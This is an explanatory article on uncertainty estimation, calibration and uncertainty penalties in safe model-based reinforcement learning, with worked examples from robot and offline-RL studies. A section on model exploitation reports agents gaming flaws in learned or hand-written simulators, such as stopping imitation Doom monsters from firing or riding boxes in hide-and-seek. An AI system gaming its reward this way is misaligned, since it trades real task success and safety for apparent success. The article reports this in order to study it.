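# Uncertainty estimation and calibration in safe reinforcement learning

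## What does it mean for a learning agent to be uncertain, and why does safety depend on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do little or no harm after training and, in stricter versions, during training. Many of its methods give the agent a learned model of its surroundings, which it can use to test an action before taking it in the world. Because such models are never exact, uncertainty estimation is used to estimate how far off each prediction might be. Calibration is how well those estimates match the actual errors.

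### Learning inside a model

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room of obstacles. The state at each moment consists of the robot's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the obstacles. The robot takes an action, such as a pair of motor commands, and a new state follows. It earns reward for progress towards the far door. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over a run.

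Doing all of this in the room would take many hours and damage a lot of furniture. The robot can instead learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps, and the robot can compare thousands of rollouts without moving. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) describes an unstable unicycle robot that learned to race this way. After 11 minutes of real driving, with the rest of its practice inside the model, its policy beat a conventional controller by a wide margin.

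A robot with only a camera cannot directly measure positions and speeds. A world model is a dynamics model that compresses observations such as images into a latent state, an internal summary, and predicts future latent states. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, uses the term more broadly for any internal model that predicts how an environment changes with an agent's actions, including plain dynamics models.

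### A limit on expected cost

A high return can go together with a lot of damage. The robot may earn most by cutting corners and clipping a chair now and then. The usual remedy is a second number, the cost, for instance 1 for every time step in contact with an obstacle. A constrained Markov decision process is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost stays at or below a limit C:

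maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ C

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later events count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as one now. A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit.

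An agent that does not know the true dynamics can compute a policy's expected cost only in its learned model. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may stay under the cost limit C in the model and exceed it in reality, because the calculation leaves out how the model's errors affect the cost.

Because the limit applies to an expected value, it can also permit rare but severe failures. Without discounting, if C is 0.1, a robot that brushes a chair leg for one step in every tenth crossing meets the limit. So does a robot that makes 99 crossings without contact and pins someone against a wall for ten steps on the hundredth. Frauenknecht and colleagues judge limits of this kind insufficient in many settings.

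A safety filter instead checks each action the policy proposes individually and substitutes a fallback, such as braking, when the action looks unsafe. It can make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe action that the filter accepts, and a false alarm is a safe action that it refuses. Making the filter stricter reduces misses but tends to increase false alarms. A filter that refuses every action has no misses, but it also prevents the robot from doing its task.

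### Where uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains no matter how much data of the same kind one collects. Someone who has taken the same bus for ten years still cannot predict the exact minute it will arrive, because traffic differs from day to day. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data of the right kind would remove it. A newcomer who has never seen the timetable is unsure when the bus will come, but a week of watching it arrive would remove most of this uncertainty.

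The robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. On dusty tiles its wheels slip a little differently each time, so a good model predicts a range of end positions. On a rug where the robot has never driven, the model has no data to base a prediction on. The distinction matters because a few passes over the rug reduce this second, epistemic uncertainty, while the robot can only allow for the slip by staying farther from the chairs. Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several separately trained networks.

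Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate under partial observability, when the agent's observations do not reveal everything that determines what happens next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Now suppose the robot's camera faces a cabinet with a person behind it. A thousand more images of the cabinet's front would not help much, but a second camera with a view behind it would. Whether the missing knowledge counts as epistemic or aleatoric therefore depends on which additional data one considers.

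### What calibration promises

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and so on. To check intervals, we count how many contain the outcome. Suppose a robot's model predicts 100 intervals for the robot's position one second ahead, each with 90% confidence, and only 70 contain the position it actually reaches. The model is overconfident. The shortfall is too large to be chance, because if the trials are independent, the count for a calibrated model would usually be within about three of 90. If all 100 intervals had contained the outcome, they would probably have been too wide.

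Calibration can be easy to achieve, and a calibrated forecaster can still be useless to a safety filter. If 5 in every 100 actions proposed by a policy would lead to a collision, a forecaster that gives every action the base rate of 5% is perfectly calibrated. A safety filter that refuses actions above a 10% risk would then accept all 100, including the five that lead to a collision (misses). With a cut-off of 3%, it would refuse all 100, including the 95 safe ones (false alarms). Every cut-off gives one of these two results, because every action has the same forecast. A useful forecaster must be calibrated and must also give different risks to safe and unsafe actions.

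A model can also be calibrated on average but overconfident in particular places. Suppose the robot's model produces 1,000 intervals at the 90% level, 900 for open floor and 100 for doorways. If 855 of the open-floor intervals and 45 of the doorway intervals contain the outcome, overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, which matches the stated 90%. But in the doorways, where people appear, coverage is only 45%.

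The count also applies only to the data that produced it. If the robot's policy changes, the robot visits other places and takes other actions there, so the old count is no longer evidence that the new intervals are reliable. Training in a model changes the policy constantly, and in a way that makes this problem worse.

### Why a policy finds its model's mistakes

Training favours actions with good predicted results, whether the prediction is good because the action is good or because the model is wrong. Suppose the robot compares 100 equally good routes using a model whose errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If it picks the route with the highest predicted return, that prediction will exceed the true return by about two and a half standard deviations of the model's error on average, even though the model is unbiased. Similarly, choosing the route with the lowest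 predicted cost tends to underestimate the true cost. For example, if the model fails to predict a chair, the route through it can have the lowest predicted cost.

Researchers call this model exploitation. In the best-known case, *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. These moves don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how much randomness the model put into its predictions. With very little, agents averaged 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the game, below the 210 of an agent acting at random. With considerably more, they averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in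 the game. At the low-randomness setting, the imitation monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so the drop from 2,086 to 193 shows the harm of training in a wrong model. The moves that put out fireballs are better evidence that training steers agents toward the model's errors.

Agents can also exploit errors in simulators that were written by hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Doom case alongside agents that found bugs in a hand-written physics simulator, including hide-and-seek players that learned to ride on top of boxes. Learned models add a further cause, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) traces to the training objective. The model learns to minimise prediction error over its data, while the agent maximises reward, so a model can have low prediction error overall and still be wrong in the few places that determine the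 agent's reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that even very accurate models are generally exploitable, meaning that some policy is better than another according to the model but worse in reality. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists among all policies unless the model ranks them exactly as they rank in reality, or all policies tie in one of the two rankings. Looking only at nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. The theorem does not establish whether training will find such a pair or how much would be lost if it did, and the paper grants that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

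Its second result is therefore of more practical use. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst error, the largest gap between the predicted and the true probability of any event one step ahead. Reversals in which model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than ε are impossible as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, does not exceed

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

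With ε = 1 and a worst error of 1%, H is 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds of driving for a robot that acts ten times a second. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises H to only 101 steps.

These are worst cases, and short horizons do seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated pendulum task and found little difference, which it says is probably because the agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. That task is fairly simple, and results from robot manipulation are less reassuring. In *DreamTrue* (2026), world models predicted the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four existing policies. The baseline predictions were too optimistic. They showed tasks being completed after failed grasps, and the fitted line would give a policy that never succeeds a success rate of almost 9%. The test involved no training against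 the world models, so their optimism was present before any optimiser could exploit it.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that as robot-arm policies trained in a world model, their success there could keep rising while their success in the environment it imitated lagged behind. Adding 1,000 recordings of the old policy to the model's original 1,500 raised average success from 75.8% to 77.5%. When the extra 1,000 came from the newly trained policy instead, success reached 82.5%. This bears on the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because the model lacked data about the states that training was leading the policy into, and more data from elsewhere helped little.

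An imperfect model can still be useful. On a real two-armed robot, *GroundedDream* (2026) found that training in a corrected world model raised the success rate by 12 percentage points over training in the uncorrected one, and by 20 points over no world-model training. Even the uncorrected model therefore added 8 points. Uncertainty estimates matter because such a model is good enough to learn from, but training tends to lead the agent to the model's errors.

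### Three questions to keep apart

Whether an uncertainty estimate makes the robot safer depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether the model is wrong in a given situation, whether the estimate reflects that error, and whether the robot is in danger there. We can check the first by comparing predictions with outcomes, the second by comparing the estimates with the sizes of the errors, and the third by counting collisions.

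When the robot first drives over a rug in the middle of an empty floor, its model predicts badly and its epistemic uncertainty is high. At worst, the robot stops a few centimetres from its target, so a filter that treats uncertainty as danger will raise a false alarm. At the top of a staircase, a model with accurate dynamics predicts the fall correctly and with little uncertainty, and only a penalty for falling keeps the robot back. If the designer forgot that penalty, better calibration will not make up for it, as Wang and colleagues also observe.

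The person behind the cabinet is the hard case. The model wrongly predicts a free path, and its uncertainty may well be low because that stretch of floor was clear in nearly all of many earlier observations. The filter then receives a confident prediction of an empty path and lets the robot continue at full speed.

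## How does a neural network estimate its own uncertainty about what happens next?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs fit the data. The simplest dynamics model predicts a single value for each part of the next state, such as a distance of 1.2 metres from the wall. That value does not indicate whether the training data contained ten thousand similar situations or none.

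Two additions let such a model estimate its uncertainty. First, each network outputs a variance with its prediction to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Second, several separately trained networks replace the single network, so that their disagreement can measure epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) combined the two. Reinforcement learning papers usually call the result a probabilistic ensemble.

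### A variance next to each prediction

Suppose a network predicts the wheeled robot's distance from the wall one second ahead. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a normal distribution. If the distance turns out to be y, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant equals

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term grows with the squared error and shrinks as the variance grows, while the first term penalizes a large variance. On dusty tiles, where the typical error is 10 cm, the average loss is lowest when σ is 10 cm. Halving σ to 5 cm would raise the average loss by 0.81, and doubling it to 20 cm would raise it by 0.32, so the loss penalizes overconfidence more than the same degree of underconfidence. The network learns how noisy the tiles are from the outcomes alone.

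This holds only where the network has outcomes to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), which brought probabilistic ensembles into model-based reinforcement learning, points out that the variance output takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. On a rug where the robot has never driven, σ could be 2 cm or 2 m, because no training example has moved it towards either value.

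### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble is meant to show where predictions are uncertain because data are lacking. The designer trains several networks, typically five, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the same data. Where data are plentiful, the networks have to fit the same outcomes, so their predictions become similar. Where there are no data, the predictions still depend on the starting weights and usually differ.

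Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ways to estimate uncertainty using 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. A common method was to train several networks on squared error alone and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Networks that also learned a variance gave better estimates, and combining several of these networks helped most for inputs far from the training data.

Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, also used five networks, but trained each on its own bootstrap sample, a random sample of the same size as the dataset, with repeats allowed. This adds variety, but each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that bootstrapping made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling provided enough variety. PETS still worked well, needing an eighth as much data as a leading model-free method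 on a simulated running task.

To combine the members, one treats each as equally likely to be right. With M members, the variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The first term is the average of the variances that the members output, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three members predict distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The aleatoric part is 0.1² = 0.010. The means lie 0.2, 0 and 0.2 from their average, so the epistemic part is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.027. The total is 0.037, nearly three quarters of it from disagreement.

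The split between noise and ignorance is only as reliable as the outputs used to compute it. On the unfamiliar rug, the first term is an average of arbitrary numbers, so part of the noise estimate may actually be ignorance.

### Boiling the ensemble down to one number

A planner or safety filter usually needs a single number for the uncertainty at each state and action. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared the formulas that existing algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset use to compute it. Among these algorithms, MOPO takes the largest variance that any ensemble member outputs, and MOReL takes the largest distance between two members' means. The paper also tested the ensemble standard deviation, which is the square root of the total variance above, and found that it ranked prediction errors slightly better than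 both.

A fourth measure, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is defined here as H₂ = −log ∫ p(x)² dx. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) chose this divergence in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* so that their safety filter would respond to missing knowledge but not to ordinary noise. The divergence also has a closed form when the members output normal distributions, which saves a lot of sampling.

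The table shows all four measures for the three predictions of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, first with each member's standard deviation set to 0.1 and then to 0.5.

| Measure | Formula | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.5 | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | maxₘ ‖Σₘ‖ | 0.010 | 0.250 | Predicted noise only |
| Largest pairwise difference | maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | 0.40 | 0.40 | Distance between means only |
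| Ensemble standard deviation | √(average variance + variance of means) | 0.19 | 0.53 | Noise and disagreement added together |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | H₂(combined) − average H₂(member) | 0.69 | 0.05 | Disagreement relative to noise |

(Σₘ is the table of variances that member m outputs when the state has several parts, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a table or vector.)

The largest predicted variance does not measure disagreement, because it would be the same if all three members had predicted exactly 1.2 metres. The largest pairwise difference does, but it tends to grow with the size of the ensemble. If the means are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.1 with ten, so a cut-off chosen for one ensemble would be too low for a bigger one. The ensemble standard deviation rises from 0.19 to 0.53 even though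 the means are unchanged, so a filter that relied on it would refuse many actions only because the floor is slippery.

The Jensen–Rényi divergence avoids that false alarm but can miss a real disagreement. The members are 40 cm apart in both columns, which matters just as much to a robot passing a chair, yet the divergence falls to 0.05 when the noise grows. For members with equal variances, it also cannot exceed the logarithm of their number, which is 1.61 for five, so once the predictions no longer overlap, a disagreement of ten metres gives the same value as one of two metres. The divergence can also be negative. For example, it is −0.09 for two members with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.0.

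### Keeping the two kinds apart over a rollout

These estimates cover one step, but a planner has to predict many. PETS starts a rollout with identical copies of the current state, called particles. It passes each particle through one member of the ensemble, samples the next state from that member's output distribution, and repeats. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on this procedure for tasks where failures have serious consequences.

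Chua and colleagues describe two ways to assign particles to ensemble members. In the first, each particle keeps the same member throughout, which keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separable. Noise causes the spread among particles that share a member, while differences between the members' averages show how much the members disagree. In the second, each particle switches to a random member at every step, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

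Switching is the more common choice. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) shows that in long rollouts, it adds disagreement to every step as if it were extra noise in the world. In the example, each step has a variance of 0.037, although the estimated noise is only 0.010. If the variances of ten such steps simply added up, the predicted positions would have a standard deviation of 61 cm instead of 32 cm. A policy would then train on situations that the real robot would rarely encounter.

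Their remedy, Infoprop, takes the disagreement out at each step. It first merges the members into one estimate, giving more weight to those with small variances. In the example the result has mean 1.2 and variance 0.010, and the members' means scatter around it with variance 0.027. Infoprop then draws a sample from one random member, say 1.5 metres, and treats it like a reading from a faulty instrument. Part of the 0.3 metre deviation stands for real wheel slip and the rest for model error. The share it credits to slip is

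K = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.027) = 0.27

The next state therefore comes from a normal distribution with mean 1.2 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 1.28 and variance (1 − 0.27) × 0.010 = 0.0073. Over many samples, the states have a variance of exactly 0.010, the estimated noise, so disagreement no longer adds to the spread of the rollout.

Infoprop still accounts for the leftover variance of 0.0073, which measures how poorly the sample determines the real next state and would be zero if the ensemble members agreed. It converts this variance into entropy, as a measure of information lost, and adds up the losses along the rollout. The rollout stops when either the loss at a single step or the total exceeds its limit. The limit for one step is the 99th percentile of the losses on recorded data. The limit for the total is a hundred times the 1st percentile, which allows about a hundred very good predictions in a row.

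On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 10 or 11 for two earlier methods, and its predicted states still matched the real ones more closely. On a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this mainly to the learning algorithm used with Infoprop. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the same entropy to determine where a safety filter may rely on the model.

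Infoprop assumes that, in the region where it uses the model, the ensemble members' errors average out and the members do not underestimate the noise. If all five members make the same mistake, the merged estimate contains it too, and the entropy stays low.

### Dropout and Gaussian processes

Training five networks takes roughly five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout instead gets several predictions from a single network. During training, each pass sets a random subset of the network's internal signals to zero, so the network has to predict well with the rest. The trained network would normally use all its signals to make predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps setting random subsets to zero. It runs the same input through the network several times and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate. This requires the memory of one network and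 a few extra passes.

The spread of dropout's predictions, however, depends partly on the fraction of units set to zero, which designers often fix without regard to the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights than as a proper calculation of the uncertainty the data leave. Dropout also does not estimate noise unless the network has a variance output.

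Gaussian processes are older and work without a neural network. To predict at a new input, a Gaussian process compares it with every stored example, using a function called a kernel that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Near the examples, the prediction follows them and its variance is small, but the variance rises to a high default value farther away. With the usual kernels, a Gaussian process is guaranteed to become uncertain far from the data, whereas an ensemble does so only if its members' predictions happen to differ there.

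The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so going from 1,000 recorded steps to 10,000 multiplies the work by a thousand. A robot that acts ten times a second records 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. Approximations that keep only a subset of representative points reduce the work. Chua and colleagues also object that popular kernels assume similar inputs have similar outcomes, which fails when a robot touches something. For example, a one-centimetre difference in position can determine whether a robot rolls past a chair leg or hits it and stops.

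*DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) compared these estimators on a curve with known noise. The training data covered two stretches of the curve, and the test also included the two ends and the gap between the stretches. The numbers below are calibration errors, the typical difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better.

| Estimator | Inside the training range | Outside it |
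|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Mean and variance learned together | 0.114 | 0.261 |
| Second network that predicts the first one's errors | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 |

An anchored ensemble pulls each member towards its own random set of weights during training, which keeps the members different where data are missing. DADEE adds the variance of such an ensemble to the output of a second network that predicts errors, so it covers both columns.

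The plain ensemble's poor score should not count against probabilistic ensembles. It had 1,805 weights, five times the 361 of a single network with one output, so its members evidently output no variance. With plenty of data, such members agree almost perfectly while the noise remains, so their spread must be too small. An anchored ensemble with a jointly learned variance, which is more similar to a probabilistic ensemble, scored 0.122 inside and 0.199 outside.

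Ataei and Dhiman then had a simulated wheeled robot circle a couch without touching it or the walls. The controller kept a safety margin proportional to the estimated standard deviation, and the designers set the required confidence. Without any margin, the robot failed on 24.2% of the steps where an obstacle constrained it. At a required confidence of 90%, this error rate was 3.7% with dropout, 0.9% with the error-predicting network, 0.4% with the anchored ensemble and 0.3% with DADEE, the combined method. At 60% and 70%, the anchored ensemble did better than DADEE, so DADEE was not consistently the best.

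At the 50% level, the controller's formula multiplies the standard deviation by zero, so the uncertainty estimate should have no influence. Yet DADEE failed in only 4.4% of steps and the anchored ensemble in 5.8%, compared with 21.7% for the error-predicting network. Some of the benefit of an ensemble here probably comes from averaging five predictions, which makes the prediction itself more accurate, rather than from the uncertainty estimate.

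### A small ensemble on a frozen world model

A world model for camera images can be too large to train five times for an ensemble. The latent state is also learned, so predictors trained alongside it have a target that keeps changing. Seo and colleagues found that ensembling the dynamics inside the world model gave weaker results.

They instead trained one world model, froze it, and added a separate ensemble of five small networks. The frozen model converts every recorded image into a latent state, which yields a dataset of latent states, actions and next latent states. The small networks use this dataset to learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, with the same negative log-likelihood loss as before. While the robot runs, the world model makes the predictions, and the small networks are used only to measure how much their predictions disagree. Running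 both takes less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

The small networks assess the step from one latent state to the next because the end point alone can be misleading. In a simplified driving example, the training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When a rollout steered the car into that area, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The resulting latent state looked ordinary, so only the transition was unusual.

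Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty. The small networks and the world model have different structures and training losses, so they can make errors on different inputs. The five small networks may make similar predictions for a push against a block that the world model predicts badly, or different predictions for one that it predicts well. They also all receive their inputs from the same frozen model, so none of them can use image information that it has discarded.

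### When the members agree and are wrong

Disagreement among ensemble members reveals an error only if they make different errors. Random starting weights make the members differ somewhat, but the members share much else.

Networks in an ensemble can make the same errors because they share the same form. If five straight lines are fitted to thousands of points from a curve, they will nearly coincide, but none will match the curve. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore assume that the model has enough capacity, or flexibility, to represent the true dynamics when they call epistemic uncertainty a good indicator of model error. Flexible networks can also make the same errors, because networks of one design tend to fill gaps in the data smoothly. If the robot has data from both sides of a narrow step in the floor but none from the step itself, every network in the ensemble may predict level ground.

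The ensemble members also share the same data. If every recording was made while a glass door stood open, all five networks will predict that the doorway is free even when the door is closed. Bootstrap sampling does not help because it redraws from the same recordings.

A network's size may also affect its uncertainty estimates. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that in networks that sort inputs into classes, epistemic uncertainty collapsed as the networks grew. One would expect the opposite, because a larger network can fit the same data with more functions, which leaves more room for disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty should also fall steadily as training data increases, but it did not. The paper does not explain the collapse, but it offers a modified ensemble that corrects both faults.

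*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests a possible reason. If each member is the average of ten independent networks, the variance between members falls to a tenth, from 0.027 to 0.0027 in the running example, because averaging cancels most of the networks' individual differences. Any error common to all the networks doesn't shrink. In the paper's experiments, averaging more networks within each member reduced the measured uncertainty and made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits showed a similar decline as the networks became wider, as if a wide network acted like an average of many narrow ones.

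Neither result comes from a dynamics model, and *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* leaves open whether the collapse also occurs when networks predict continuous quantities, such as positions. If it does, replacing a robot's networks with larger ones could shrink their disagreement on the unfamiliar rug without any new observations of it. A filter that kept its old cut-off would then let more unsafe actions through.

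## How is uncertainty turned into a cost?

The simplest way to make an agent act on its uncertainty is to add an uncertainty penalty to the cost of each step when it plans. The penalty is the uncertainty in the agent's prediction of that step, multiplied by a number called the penalty weight. If the weight is large enough, any policy that stays within the cost limit in the model is guaranteed to stay within it in reality. But the weight needed for this guarantee is so large that practical algorithms use much smaller ones.

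### From one-step errors to the cost of a whole run

Take any policy π. Let J(π) be its true expected discounted cost and Ĵ(π) the cost that the model predicts. Let V(s) be the true expected discounted cost from state s onwards, and let d(s, a) be the model's error for action a in state s, measured as the largest gap between the predicted and the true probability of any event one step ahead. The simulation lemma limits how far J can exceed Ĵ, given these one-step errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give a proof for rewards, and Ma and colleagues adapt it to costs:

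1. Imagine runs whose first j steps follow the model and whose later steps follow reality. With j = 0 the whole run is real, so its expected cost is J(π). As j grows, the expected cost approaches Ĵ(π).
2. Compare the run for j with the run for j + 1. Both follow the model to a state s and an action a. One then takes a real step and the other a modelled step, and after that both continue in reality. Their expected costs therefore differ only by γʲ⁺¹ times the difference between the average V after a real step and the average V after a modelled step.
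3. Add up these differences for every j. The intermediate costs cancel, which leaves exactly J(π) − Ĵ(π).
4. If V always lies between 0 and β, each difference in average V is at most β × d(s, a), because moving a probability of d from one set of outcomes to another changes the average by at most that much.

The result is

J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) + γβ · E_model[ Σ γᵗ d(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where E_model is the average over rollouts in the model. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, β = 1/(1−γ), the cost of paying 1 at every step forever.

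The agent does not know d, but suppose it has an estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than d. With u in place of d, the two terms add up to the policy's cost in the model when each step has cost c + γβu instead of c. The agent can calculate this sum without acting in the real environment. If it is at most C, so is the policy's real cost.

The lemma bounds each error by its worst possible consequence. Suppose the model predicts a free path, but the robot actually has a 5% chance of touching a chair leg. If the robot would then get stuck there forever, the model has missed a cost of 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.95 at γ = 0.99, which is exactly what the bound allows for. If the robot would only brush the leg for one step, the missed cost is about 0.05. The penalty is the same in both cases, because d measures only how much probability the model has misplaced, regardless of how bad the missed outcome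 is.

### Subtracting uncertainty from reward

Uncertainty penalties of this kind became popular in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot correct its model by trying things out. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, replaces the reward r with r − λu. In the theory, λ = γ·r_max/(1−γ) for rewards of size at most r_max. By the same lemma, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return.

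Let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy π accumulates in the model. Because MOPO's policy maximises this lower bound, its true return is at least that of any other policy π minus 2λε(π). One λε(π) is the penalty, and the other bounds the gap between π's true return and its return in the model. ε(π) should be small for the policy that collected the data, so MOPO's policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

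In practice, u is the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member outputs. It measures predicted noise and comes with no guarantee. Yu and colleagues mostly chose λ (from 1 and 5) and the rollout length by comparing final scores in the real environment. An agent restricted to recorded data would not have those scores.

They also used the model's true prediction error as the penalty, to test how much a better estimate would help. The table shows average returns on simulated running tasks. In the last two, the agent had to jump or run at an angle, although the data came from agents trained to run straight ahead.

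| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

On the first task, the estimated penalties barely changed the average, while using the true error as the penalty raised it by 9%. The penalties mattered most when the policy had to go beyond the data. Even there, the −981 overstates the benefit, because the standard deviation across runs was 5,625 and the unpenalised algorithm on which MOPO builds averaged 2,971. On the jumping task, penalising the true error worked no better than penalising the estimates. Knowing the exact error may therefore not help much, perhaps because the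 size of an error does not determine its effect on the return.

A penalised policy could also go only so far beyond its data. When Yu and colleagues increased the ant's required angle from 30 to 45 degrees, the policy still performed fairly well, but its average return fell to 841 at 60 degrees and was negative at 90.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. If the largest distance between two ensemble members' predictions exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. Suppose the robot's shortest route crosses three steps of unfamiliar rug. Under MOPO, the robot can accept the penalty for three uncertain steps and continue, but under MOReL the modelled run ends at the edge of the rug, so the robot learns to go around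 it.

MOReL also limits how much its pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's return. If the learned model's error is at most α wherever MOReL treats it as reliable, the overestimate is at most 2γα·R_max/(1−γ)², apart from errors about the starting state. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and a model error of only 1%, this bound is 198. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so the overestimate could not exceed 200 even without the guarantee.

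In experiments, though, the HALT state made learning stable. Without it, performance often collapsed after a few hundred policy updates, a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. With it, the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the true return. Across 12 standard datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, although MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets. MOReL's higher average does not prove that a cut-off is better than a gradual penalty, because the two methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy.

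*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a cut-off, ending a rollout when it enters an uncertain region, but gives a reward of zero from then on instead of a large negative one. This discourages the agent from entering such regions only if it could have expected positive rewards by continuing. If every step has a negative reward, the agent would benefit from ending the rollout early.

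### Adding uncertainty to the cost

Extra reward can outweigh a penalty subtracted from the reward. A robot that gets enough reward for crossing the rug quickly will cross it, however uncertain its model's predictions are. Ma and colleagues' method, CAP (Conservative and Adaptive Penalty), instead adds the uncertainty to the cost, which must stay within the limit C, so extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

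For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that needs only a count of past visits. Let |S| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and n(s, a) the number of times that the agent has taken action a in state s. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is nowhere larger than

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8·n(s, a)) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

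Any policy that stays within the limit under the inflated cost c + γβu then also stays within it under the real cost. Replacing δ with δ/K extends this guarantee to all K rounds of training, so that with probability 1 − δ, no policy the agent tries in any round exceeds the limit. Most safe reinforcement learning methods are designed only to produce a safe policy by the end of training, so this guarantee is stronger.

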